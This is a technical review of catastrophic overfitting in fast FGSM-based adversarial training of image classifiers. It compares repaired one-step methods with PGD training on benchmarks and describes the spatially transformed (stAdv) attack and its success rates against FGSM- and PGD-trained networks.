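Andriushchenko and Flammarion found one possible source of the bending in a much smaller network, which they trained with FGSM at 10/255. It had a single layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the image. Its robustness collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and it kept growing while the others did not.

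The layer passes on a filter's output only where it is positive. This filter's output was mostly negative on an unaltered image, but a little noise made nearly half of the values positive. The gradient then changed direction because different parts of the network contributed to it. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this one filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They could not find a particular filter responsible in the deep network.

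### Competing explanations

**Local non-linearity.** If bending of the loss causes the collapse, the two should occur together, and limiting the bending or its effect on FGSM should help. Good evidence supports this. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, measured how much the gradient changes between an image and its FGSM version. During FGSM training this change surged just as PGD accuracy collapsed, while during PGD training it stayed small. Shortening the FGSM step also helps, because a shorter step has less room to overshoot. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced the step from 8/255 to 7/255, robust accuracy with early stopping rose from 36.35% to 45.35%.

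Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prevented the collapse by penalising low gradient alignment, which is stronger evidence for the non-linearity explanation than the timing alone. It isn't conclusive, because the same penalty failed in all three runs reported at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse even at 32/255, so differences in the training set-up may matter. The explanation also leaves open why the loss becomes non-linear so suddenly.

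*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis by Runqi Lin, examines training images for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. In the calculation above, these are images with c greater than 2S/ε. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which creates more of them. This feedback loop could turn a slow change into a sudden one.

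The loop requires such images to exist before the collapse. In Lin's experiment at 16/255, they were already present in epoch 8, and the network collapsed in epoch 9. Suppressing them prevented the collapse. This explanation is part of the non-linearity account, since it identifies the images around which the loss is most non-linear.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also finds that some images are more likely than others to cause a collapse. With a fast training method called ATTA, a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 or 18/255, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero when the training set contained only images with large gradients, but did not collapse when it contained only images with small gradients. Images with a small margin for the correct label, like those that failed first in Pan's runs, often have large gradients too, because the gradient of the cross-entropy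 loss grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. These papers may therefore describe overlapping groups of images, though none of them checks this.

Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak backdoor triggers. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally until an image contains a certain pattern, the trigger, which makes it return a chosen label. On their account, a network trained with FGSM learns to predict the label from the perturbation as well as from the image content, which resembles label leaking.

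If they are right, FGSM perturbations for images of the same class should share a pattern, and removing that pattern should prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised what the perturbations within each class had in common. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM with a random start finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 with the penalty, compared with 0.00% without it.

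Another of their results is harder to explain with triggers. In a stable network, the FGSM perturbations of different classes formed separate groups, but in a collapsed network the groups overlapped completely. A trigger for the class "ship" ought to differ from one for "cat". Zhao and colleagues reply that the part specific to each class is small, which is why they call the triggers weak. Bending would also explain the overlap, since an unreliable gradient is unlikely to reflect the content of the image.

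High accuracy on FGSM images is not enough to distinguish a trigger from bending either. A strong trigger should make these images easier to classify than unaltered ones, but strong bending can do the same. At the end of the collapsed ResNet-18 runs, FGSM accuracy was lower than clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (76.62% against 80.80%) but higher on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes (47.41% against 39.40%).

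Changing the images gives better evidence for some kind of shortcut. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused the collapse by adding features to ordinary photographs. These features help identify the class but are not enough for robust classification on their own. The content of the images can therefore help cause the collapse, even when the training attack stays the same. Bending the loss lets the network use helpful features that an effective attack would otherwise make unreliable. The experiment does not show that the FGSM perturbation itself is a trigger.

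Pan attributes the loss of robustness to random drift in the weights. If the training loss is almost flat in the direction that destroys robustness, random variation between batches can move the weights in that direction with nothing to pull them back. Averaging the weights over many batches should cancel most of this drift and preserve robustness, as it did in his runs.

This argument assumes the drift has no preferred direction, but Pan reports that plain FGSM training violates that assumption. When he reset the weights to their average each time robustness fell, the average kept deteriorating too, and he concludes that the drift has a persistent bias. In published training records from a benchmark of fast methods, the averaged weights collapsed in four of 11 CIFAR-10 runs, between 6 and 24 epochs after the current weights did. So the flat loss explains why the network does not recover,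 but something other than chance must be pushing the weights in plain FGSM training. The benefit of bending the loss is a plausible candidate.

### Whether the explanations are compatible

The explanations for this collapse are mostly compatible because they describe different aspects of one event. Features in the images make a shortcut worth learning, and the network learns it by making its loss surface more curved. The curvature first appears around images where the FGSM perturbation already lowers the loss instead of raising it. The training loss is flat around the new weights, so they can stay there. No single experiment has followed this whole sequence, so it remains a reconstruction.

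The sources disagree about whether the collapse lowers the training loss. Training is supposed to reward the network for bending the loss, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network the loss on FGSM images fell while the loss on PGD images grew about tenfold. Pan, however, found no lower training loss at the collapsed end of his lines.

Part of this difference may come from label smoothing, which Pan used in training and which spreads some of the target probability over every class. With a smoothing value of 0.4, as usually defined, a perfect ten-class network still has a loss of about 1.44, and one that guesses at random has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a change of 7.5% would cover about a sixth of the range between those two values. The loss therefore varies more along the path than the percentage suggests, although PGD accuracy still varies far more.

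The sources also disagree about whether the damage is confined to a few weights. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain outliers, weights far from the average of their layer, and that penalising these prevented the collapse. Pan took the groups of weights that had changed most and restored their pre-collapse values, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. This is evidence against a shortcut confined to a few layers, but weaker evidence against outliers, because they could be scattered across the whole network.

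Preventing the collapse does little to show which explanation is right. Researchers have prevented it by penalising curvature, low alignment, backfiring examples, shared patterns or outlying weights. If these are all steps in one chain of events, stopping any of them would prevent the collapse, regardless of which came first.

### When the collapse begins

The perturbation budget has the clearest effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at each whole-number budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five seeds per setting. Up to 6/255, FGSM training did about as well as PGD training. Above that, plain FGSM failed, while FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255 but had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the methods performed similarly only up to 4/255. Two-step PGD also collapsed, but at higher budgets.

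The calculation above suggests that the budget matters because FGSM starts to overshoot when c exceeds S/ε, so doubling the budget halves the curvature needed. Step length also matters, even when the budget is fixed. Wong and colleagues found that, with a random start and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy improved as the step grew to 10/255, but steps longer than 11/255 led to collapse.

On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with perturbations of 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. They were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs over several seeds, so this difference may be due to chance.

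The evidence on network size is limited. The four-filter network shows that a model need not be large or deep to collapse, and Mądry and colleagues' simple and wide networks both failed. Neither result shows whether larger networks collapse sooner. Testing this would require training networks of several sizes with the same budget and schedule and recording when each one fails.

Longer training gives the collapse more time to occur, but there is no fixed number of safe epochs. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports collapse after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10, close to the 19 to 21 that Pan reports, while *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports it at around epoch 30 in one setting and epoch 180 in another. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and FGSM with a random start, Lin saw collapse in epoch 9 and Zhao and colleagues saw it in epoch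 13. These results are consistent with collapse starting earlier at larger budgets, but the experiments also used different learning-rate schedules, which Wong and colleagues identify as another influence.

Whether a run collapses also depends on chance. A one-step method that Pan designed collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in their random seed. Adding measurements during training altered the sequence of random numbers and changed which seeds led to collapse.

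## Repaired one-step training measured against PGD training

Repairing one-step training is worthwhile only if the repaired network is nearly as robust as a PGD-trained one and takes much less computation to train. For years this was hard to judge because researchers tested their methods on different networks, with different training schedules and sometimes with extra data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) removed most of those differences by reimplementing more than twenty training methods in one codebase and running them under the same conditions. Most of the methods keep FGSM's single gradient step but change where that step starts, how large it is or what loss the network minimises.

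### How the main repairs work

The simplest repair adds noise before the step. Wong and colleagues draw a random number η between −ε and ε for each pixel value, compute the gradient at the noisy image, take a step of size α, and cut the total change back to ε:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

"Fast Is Better than Free" recommends a step size of α = 1.25ε. If the sign of a pixel's loss gradient is independent of its random starting noise, about five-eighths of the pixel values end up at the ±ε limit and the rest fall short of it. The average size of the change is about 0.86ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM.

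N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, draws the noise from a range twice as wide, −2ε to 2ε, and takes a step of ε. It does not clip the total change to ε, although pixel values must stay within the valid range. A pixel value can move by up to 3ε, and about half of them move by more than ε. The average change, calculated as before, is 1.25ε. These perturbations are larger than those of the version with clipping, yet N-FGSM resists collapse better. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, point out that this undermines one explanation of why noise helps, which is that noise and clipping make the perturbations smaller.

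Andriushchenko and Flammarion repair one-step training by adding a penalty, λ(1 − A), to the loss on images altered by FGSM with a random start. Here A is the gradient alignment defined in the previous section. Teymourian and colleagues set λ to 0.2, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion recommend. The penalty is slow to compute because it contains a gradient with respect to the image, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the parameters.

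FGSM-PGI, by Jia and colleagues, stores the perturbation it computes for each training image and starts from it in the next epoch. The attack still takes one gradient step at a time, but its steps accumulate over the epochs, somewhat as PGD's do within a single batch. This takes a lot of memory because each perturbation is as large as its image. Perturbations for a million photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 600 GB in 32-bit numbers. A related method, FGSM-UAP, saves memory by keeping only a few universal perturbations, patterns that each work on many images.

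Free-AT, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019, uses each backward pass twice:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the network with the gradient for the parameters, and update the perturbation with the gradient for the images.
3. Repeat with the same batch, usually eight times in all, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

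The attack therefore needs no passes of its own, but each of its steps comes from a slightly older version of the network.

### Counting the passes

Teymourian and colleagues count the forward and backward passes each method makes per batch, including those used to update the parameters. Their own method, SORA, needs the same number of passes as FGSM.

| Training method | Forward passes per batch | Backward passes per batch |
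|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 2 |
| SORA | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 2 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 3 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 |

PGD-10 needs 5.5 times as many passes as N-FGSM, but the measured difference in training time is smaller. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM in Pan and Yao's benchmark and 4.0 times as long in You and Lee's *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025), where PGD-10 took 2.34 hours and N-FGSM took 0.58.

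The count understates the computation needed for gradient alignment, because differentiating a gradient is counted as an ordinary backward pass. In Pan and Yao's runs, training with this penalty took about three times as long as FGSM with a random start. Free-AT doesn't fit the table because it makes eight passes per batch but trains for fewer epochs. In the ten epochs Teymourian and colleagues used, each image goes through the network 80 times, compared with 60 times in 30 epochs of N-FGSM.

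### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. They ran every method with three random seeds for 100 epochs per run, using the same optimiser, label smoothing and weight averaging, and no outside data. Pan and Yao do not state the perturbation budget, but the accuracies are similar to those reported in other papers at 8/255.

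In the table, each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The times are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time (s) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 / 37.28 | 1,996 | 39.50 / 16.62 | 39.99 / 14.87 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 / 43.09 | 1,902 | 49.00 / 21.42 | 43.91 / 16.33 |
| Free-AT | 75.20 / 44.34 | 1,979 | 48.98 / 21.76 | 36.06 / 13.51 |
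| N-FGSM | 78.59 / 47.77 | 1,941 | 53.22 / 24.86 | 47.50 / 18.79 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.39 / 47.99 | 5,612 | 54.61 / 25.37 | 45.43 / 17.87 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 / 49.89 | 2,647 | 56.61 / 26.29 | 47.89 / 19.55 |
| LIET | 80.68 / 49.99 | 2,605 | 50.47 / 26.64 | 44.80 / 19.88 |
| NuAT | 80.98 / 50.10 | 2,937 | 52.63 / 14.41 | 26.63 / 10.20 |
| PGD, no weight averaging | 85.35 / 44.33 | 6,954 | 59.11 / 21.44 | 51.37 / 17.04 |
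| PGD, weight averaging | 82.36 / 50.49 | 7,027 | 57.62 / 26.90 | 48.07 / 19.77 |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and altered images.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. The claim that they surpass it holds mainly against PGD without weight averaging. Because the one-step methods all use averaging, PGD with averaging is the fairer reference. No one-step method in the benchmark beats it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. LIET beats it on Tiny-ImageNet by 0.11 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the PGD result across seeds.

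The claim that repaired one-step training matches PGD training has better support. On all three datasets, FGSM-PGI comes within about 0.6 points of PGD with averaging, and on CIFAR-10 it takes 38% of the time. However, it used 18.57 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.56 GB for N-FGSM. Gradient alignment's training time scales worst. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 for PGD, and scored 1.9 points lower.

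The ranking depends on the test attack. Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, LIET scores 55.97% and FGSM-PGI 55.82%, both ahead of the 54.17% for PGD training with averaging, but both fall behind it under AutoAttack. One-step training can leave errors that PGD misses, even when the network hasn't collapsed, so testing these methods only with PGD overstates their robustness.

The benchmark also partly hides collapse. Pan and Yao used early stopping based on PGD-10 accuracy, so a network that loses its robustness late in training is scored on the robustness it had earlier. This probably explains why plain FGSM scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10 in their benchmark but 0.00% in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. Some of the instability is still visible. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 0.41 for N-FGSM.

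Pan and Yao helped design LIET and the FGSM-UAP methods, so they were partly testing their own work. They did not design FGSM-PGI or NuAT. NuAT had the best one-step score on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets, so FGSM-PGI is the strongest independent evidence for their conclusion.

### SORA

SORA adjusts the length of the FGSM step to the shape of the loss. Teymourian and colleagues arrived at this method by testing a collapsed network with FGSM at different budgets. The network classified 91.33% of images correctly at 5/255 but only 38.17% at 3/255, although the smaller change should be easier to resist. It had learned to resist steps of roughly the length used in training, and the perturbed images that caused errors lay closer to the original.

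To find a better length, SORA compares two slopes along the FGSM direction: S at the start of the step and S′ at the end. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the loss peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - S'/S}$$

where α is the length of the step just taken. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss changes by δ − δ²/8, the slope is 1 at the start and −1 at δ = 8. The formula gives 8/(1 + 1) = 4, which is the peak that FGSM missed. If S′ is at least as large as S, the loss is not bending downwards, and SORA uses the longest step it allows.

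Measuring S′ takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the network needs to continue only one layer further, to the image. Teymourian and colleagues make the formula more stable by replacing the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and capping the result at 2ε. They average the ratio over recent batches and apply the average to the next one. SORA then adds noise between −ε and ε to each pixel value and moves it by a random amount between 0 and α*, without limiting the total change to ε.

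The SORA experiments used six datasets, including two medical ones, PathMNIST (images of colorectal tissue) and TissueMNIST (greyscale images of kidney cells). The perturbation budget was 8/255, except on TissueMNIST, where it was 3/255. The pairs below are again clean and AutoAttack accuracy, for an 18-layer residual network.

| Dataset | SORA | N-FGSM | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.90 / 43.83 | 79.05 / 43.95 | 83.78 / 42.30 | 79.37 / 46.15 |
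| CIFAR-100 | 54.74 / 21.56 | 53.43 / 21.75 | 58.65 / 20.72 | 53.57 / 22.88 |
| PathMNIST | 84.88 / 35.54 | 74.86 / 1.90 | 83.49 / 40.84 | 77.62 / 50.70 |
| TissueMNIST | 58.86 / 47.06 | 57.47 / 48.15 | 59.40 / 46.75 | 57.75 / 48.56 |

On CIFAR-10, SORA and N-FGSM perform almost equally well. SORA's step stayed at its cap there except in a few early batches, so the adjustment had little effect, and SORA was essentially another way of adding a lot of noise. On PathMNIST the step kept changing, and removing the adjustment lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step lengths lowered it only to 45.35%, which is weak support for Teymourian and colleagues' view that variety in the perturbations is what prevents collapse.

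SORA's large lead over N-FGSM on PathMNIST needs some qualification. Teymourian and colleagues used this dataset to set two of SORA's parameters. When they halved N-FGSM's step, its accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 18.84% to 37.08%, much closer to SORA's 43.56%. The same change lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%, so N-FGSM does seem to need tuning for each dataset, as they argue. SORA is also sensitive to its settings, and raising its constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its accuracy on PathMNIST to 19.90%.

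Their own results include exceptions to their claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting. With a wide residual network on Tiny-ImageNet, SORA scored 14.31% under AutoAttack, below N-FGSM's 16.58%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA led 18.56% to 15.52%, but this was a single run with no PGD-trained network for comparison.

PGD-2 is a stronger competitor to SORA. It needs 50% more passes, but on PathMNIST it is 5.3 points more robust, with clean accuracy 1.4 points lower.

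### The quadratic upper bound

You and Lee leave the attack unchanged and replace the loss on the altered image with a larger quantity. Let z be the network's logits on the unaltered image and z′ its logits on the altered one. Let p be the list of probabilities on the unaltered image, and let y be 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Then

$$L(z') \le L(z) + (z'-z)\cdot(p-y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert z'-z\rVert_2^2$$

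The bound holds because the cross-entropy loss, as a function of the logits, has curvature of at most ½, so a parabola with curvature ½ that is tangent to the loss at z lies on or above it everywhere. Training on the right-hand side lowers the loss on the unaltered image and penalises any large change in the logits, even one that leaves the prediction correct.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a logit of 2 and the other label 0, and an attack lowers the first logit to 0. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69, but the bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 1 = 1.37, about twice the true loss. You and Lee warn that this overestimate can reduce clean accuracy, so they also test a version that moves gradually from the bound back to the usual loss during training.

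The bound applies only to the altered image that the attack produces, so it guarantees nothing about worse images that the attack missed. This may be why it does not make up for a poor attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the bound throughout training with randomly started FGSM lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48% and clean accuracy from 84.32% to 71.13%. You and Lee suggest that the bound smooths the loss around uninformative images.

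The bound helped several other methods. It raised N-FGSM from 45.17% to 47.00% and gradient alignment from 45.75% to 47.33%, but their clean accuracy fell by 0.5 and 3.2 points, respectively. FGSM-PGI barely changed, going from 48.41% to 48.35%. The bound added 0.12 hours to N-FGSM's training time.

With the bound, N-FGSM comes within 1.3 points of ordinary PGD-10 training, which scored 48.33%. But the bound also raised PGD-10's score to 49.91%. When both methods use it, the gap is 2.9 points, close to the 3.2 points when neither does. The results are therefore better evidence that the loss function is useful than that one-step training is catching up. All these numbers are You and Lee's own, and their table gives no spread across seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

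### What one-step training gives up

The three papers use different training schedules, so their absolute accuracies are hard to compare, but each includes a PGD-trained network. The table gives the difference in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, between each one-step network and the PGD-trained network in the same paper. For Pan and Yao, the reference is PGD with weight averaging.

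| Method | Pan and Yao | Teymourian and colleagues | You and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | −7.4 | −3.7 | −5.0 |
| Free-AT | −6.2 | −3.9 | −7.0 |
| Gradient alignment | −2.5 | −3.7 | −2.6 |
| N-FGSM | −2.7 | −2.2 | −3.2 |
| FGSM-PGI | −0.6 | Not tested | +0.1 |

At the usual budget, N-FGSM has two to three points lower robust accuracy than PGD training and takes about a quarter of the training time. FGSM-PGI loses less than one point, if there is enough memory for its stored perturbations. These comparisons are the most trustworthy because none of the three papers comes from the designers of either method. The gap can be far larger on other data, such as the 15 points between SORA and PGD-10 on PathMNIST.

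One-step training does not reliably keep more clean accuracy than PGD training. N-FGSM's clean accuracy was 0.3 points below that of PGD training in two of the papers and 3.8 points below in Pan and Yao's. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests, gradient alignment kept 3.0 points more clean accuracy than PGD-10 but was 3.7 points less robust. PGD-2 had nearly the same robustness as gradient alignment in those tests and 1.4 points more clean accuracy.

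Much of this is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which depends on the strength of the training attack. When Teymourian and colleagues raised SORA's maximum step size from 1.5ε to 2.5ε, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 84% to 76%, while accuracy under PGD-10 rose from about 46% to 49%. A method that keeps more clean accuracy may simply be using a weaker training attack.

The gap between one-step and PGD training is smaller at small perturbation budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM kept up with PGD up to 6/255. But on TissueMNIST, plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start both collapsed at 3/255, scoring 0.04% and 0.12% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM did not collapse and finished only 0.4 points behind PGD-10.

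The repaired methods differ more from one another at large budgets. Teymourian and colleagues trained four one-step methods on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Under PGD-10, N-FGSM kept 29.23% accuracy and SORA 27.12%, while MultiGrad, which changes only the pixels whose gradients have the same sign across several random starts, fell to 0.00%. SORA's clean accuracy was 67.66%, 6.5 points above N-FGSM's. Neither Teymourian and colleagues nor the other two papers report a PGD-trained network at that budget, so these experiments do not measure how much accuracy the one-step methods lose relative to PGD training.

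The nearest evidence comes from attacking CIFAR-10 networks with budgets larger than the 8/255 usually used in training. Under PGD at 17/255, the PGD-trained network had 16.96% accuracy, compared with 14.21% for N-FGSM and 10.64% for FGSM with a random start. At 3/255, the random-start network was 1.3 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one.

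## The spatially transformed attack and its success against FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks

PGD training and the repaired one-step methods all aim to make networks robust to small changes in pixel values. The spatially transformed attack (stAdv) warps the image instead. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack and tested it on FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks. It is still used as a test, for example in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which runs it on CIFAR-10 networks alongside ℓ∞, ℓ2 and recolouring attacks.

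### The flow field

stAdv gives each pixel i of the new image a displacement vector (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ), with a horizontal and a vertical part. The vector points to the place in the original image from which the new pixel takes its value. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its flow field contains 2,048 numbers. FGSM and PGD can change 3,072 numbers in the same image, because they alter the three colour values of a pixel separately, while stAdv moves them together.

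The vector usually points to a place between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q\in N(u,v)} x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)\,(1-|v-v_q|)$$

Here (u, v) is the location the vector points to, N(u, v) contains the four pixels around it, and (u_q, v_q) is the position of pixel q. If the location is 0.3 pixels to the right of one pixel and 0.2 pixels below it, that pixel gets a weight of 0.56, its right-hand neighbour 0.24, the pixel below 0.14 and the diagonal one 0.06. The result changes continuously with the displacement, so backpropagation can compute a gradient with respect to the flow field.

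### The objective and the solver

The attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for the flow field f that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f\ \big[\,L_{adv}(x,f) + \tau\,L_{flow}(f)\,\big]$$

The first term is the misclassification loss. If z is the list of logits for the warped image,

$$L_{adv}(x,f) = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ \kappa\big)$$

The constant κ controls how confident the network has to be in the wrong answer, and Xiao and colleagues set it to 0. If "cat" has the highest logit, 5, and the target "dog" has 3, the loss is 2. The loss reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and from then on the solver can only improve the objective by making the warp smoother.

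The second term penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently:

$$L_{flow}(f) = \sum_p \sum_{q\in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

where q runs over the neighbours of pixel p. This is a form of total variation, a measure of unevenness that researchers also use to remove noise from images.

Suppose each pixel has four neighbours and a single pixel moves by 0.3 while the rest stay still. The pixel differs from each neighbour by 0.3 and the sum counts every pair twice, so the penalty is 2.4. If a block of 5 by 5 pixels moves by the same amount, only the pairs along its outline differ, so the penalty is 12, five times as much for 25 times as many pixels. The penalty per pixel moved is therefore lower when whole regions move together. Shifting the entire image by one vector has no penalty, however long the vector is.

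The weight τ balances the two terms. Xiao and colleagues set it to 0.05 in their main experiments. At that value, moving the single pixel adds 0.12 to the objective, so the move lowers the objective overall only if it narrows the gap between the logits by more than 0.12. For another set of example images, they searched values from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find the smallest deformation that still fooled the network.

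They minimised the objective with L-BFGS, a solver that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and uses the estimate to choose each step. A backtracking line search shortens any step that fails to lower the objective enough.

### Why the warp gathers at edges

When a pixel has value 0.1 and its right-hand neighbour has value 0.9, an edge runs between them. If the flow field moves the pixel 0.3 of the way to its neighbour, its new value is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The change of 0.24 is about 61/255, more than seven times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. If the two values are 0.50 and 0.51, the same move gives 0.503, a change of less than 1/255. A pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 could change the 0.50 pixel by about ten times as much.

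The gradient shows the same contrast. For a small horizontal move between a left-hand pixel and a right-hand one, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta u_i} = g_i\,(x_{right}-x_{left})$$

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the new pixel's value. With the same gᵢ, the slope is 80 times steeper at the edge than in the nearly even patch. The penalty charges the same for a displacement in either place, so the solver gains most by moving pixels at edges.

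The flow fields that Xiao and colleagues drew fit this calculation. On an MNIST digit the displacements lay mainly along the outline of the stroke, and on a CIFAR-10 aeroplane the larger ones were near its edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, although the picture contained other objects. These are single images chosen as illustrations. Xiao and colleagues also point out that the early layers of a network extract edges, which would make edges a good target even without the effect of contrast.

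Local contrast also limits the attack. The four interpolation weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each new pixel value lies between the darkest and brightest of the four pixels it comes from.

### Comparing a displacement with a change in brightness

The edge example shows that no fixed conversion exists between pixel budgets and spatial budgets, since a move of 0.3 pixels changed the pixel value by 61 levels at the edge and by less than one level elsewhere. Keeping the change at that edge within 8/255 would limit the displacement to 0.04 of a pixel, and the attack would then have almost no effect in the rest of the image. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the 0.3-pixel move would let PGD change every pixel value by almost a quarter of the full range.

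stAdv as first published has no budget at all. The penalty discourages uneven movement, but nothing sets a maximum, and one success rate can cover warps of very different sizes. In the examples that Xiao and colleagues measured, the typical displacement was about 19 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. On MNIST its standard deviation was larger than its mean. Later versions of the attack set a hard limit on displacement.

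Human judgement offers a rough common scale. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 participants warped versions of ImageNet-type photographs, each beside its original for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 judgements, participants chose the warped image 47.01% of the time (±1.96 points), where perfect realism would give 50%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the warped images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

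Participants probably had a slight preference for the original photographs, since guessing in a study of this size would usually give a result within two percentage points of 50%. The photographs were 299 pixels wide, so the study does not establish that warps look equally natural on the much smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 images used to test the trained networks. It also includes no FGSM or PGD images for comparison.

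*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures how noticeable both kinds of attack are to people. Participants saw an original photograph and an altered version one after the other, for a second each, and said whether they were the same. The study collected about 1,000 judgements for each attack at each limit. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is the false-alarm rate.

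| ℓ∞ limit | Judged different | stAdv displacement limit | Judged different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7% | 0.025 | 8% |
| 4/255 | 11% | 0.05 | 17% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 0.1 | 37% |

On these photographs, a pixel budget of 8/255 was about as visible as a displacement limit of 0.1. The middle row matches less well, and the correspondence may not hold for smaller images or handwritten digits. It also depends on what viewers are asked. At the largest limit, more than a third of the warped images looked different from their originals, but Xiao and colleagues asked only which image was more realistic, and a visibly altered image can still look real.

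The same paper tested automatic measures of distance against these judgements. The best measure, which compares the internal activations of AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. Distances in pixel values varied widely between types of attack, even when people found the attacks about equally visible.

### Success rates on trained networks

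stAdv almost always made undefended networks, those trained only on unaltered images, predict the attacker's chosen label. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99.56% against ResNet-32, a small residual network, and 98.84% against a wide residual network with about 100 times as many parameters. On MNIST, the rates against three small networks, A, B and C, were between 99.95% and 100%.

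They then tested the attack on versions of the same five networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which searches for a small change to the pixels. The numbers are attack success rates, so a lower number means a more robust network.

| Network | Training | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
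|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | FGSM | 4.3% | 4.6% | 32.62% |
| MNIST, A | PGD | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, B | FGSM | 6.0% | 4.5% | 50.17% |
| MNIST, B | PGD | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, C | FGSM | 3.22% | 0.86% | 30.44% |
| MNIST, C | PGD | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | FGSM | 13.10% | 11.9% | 43.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
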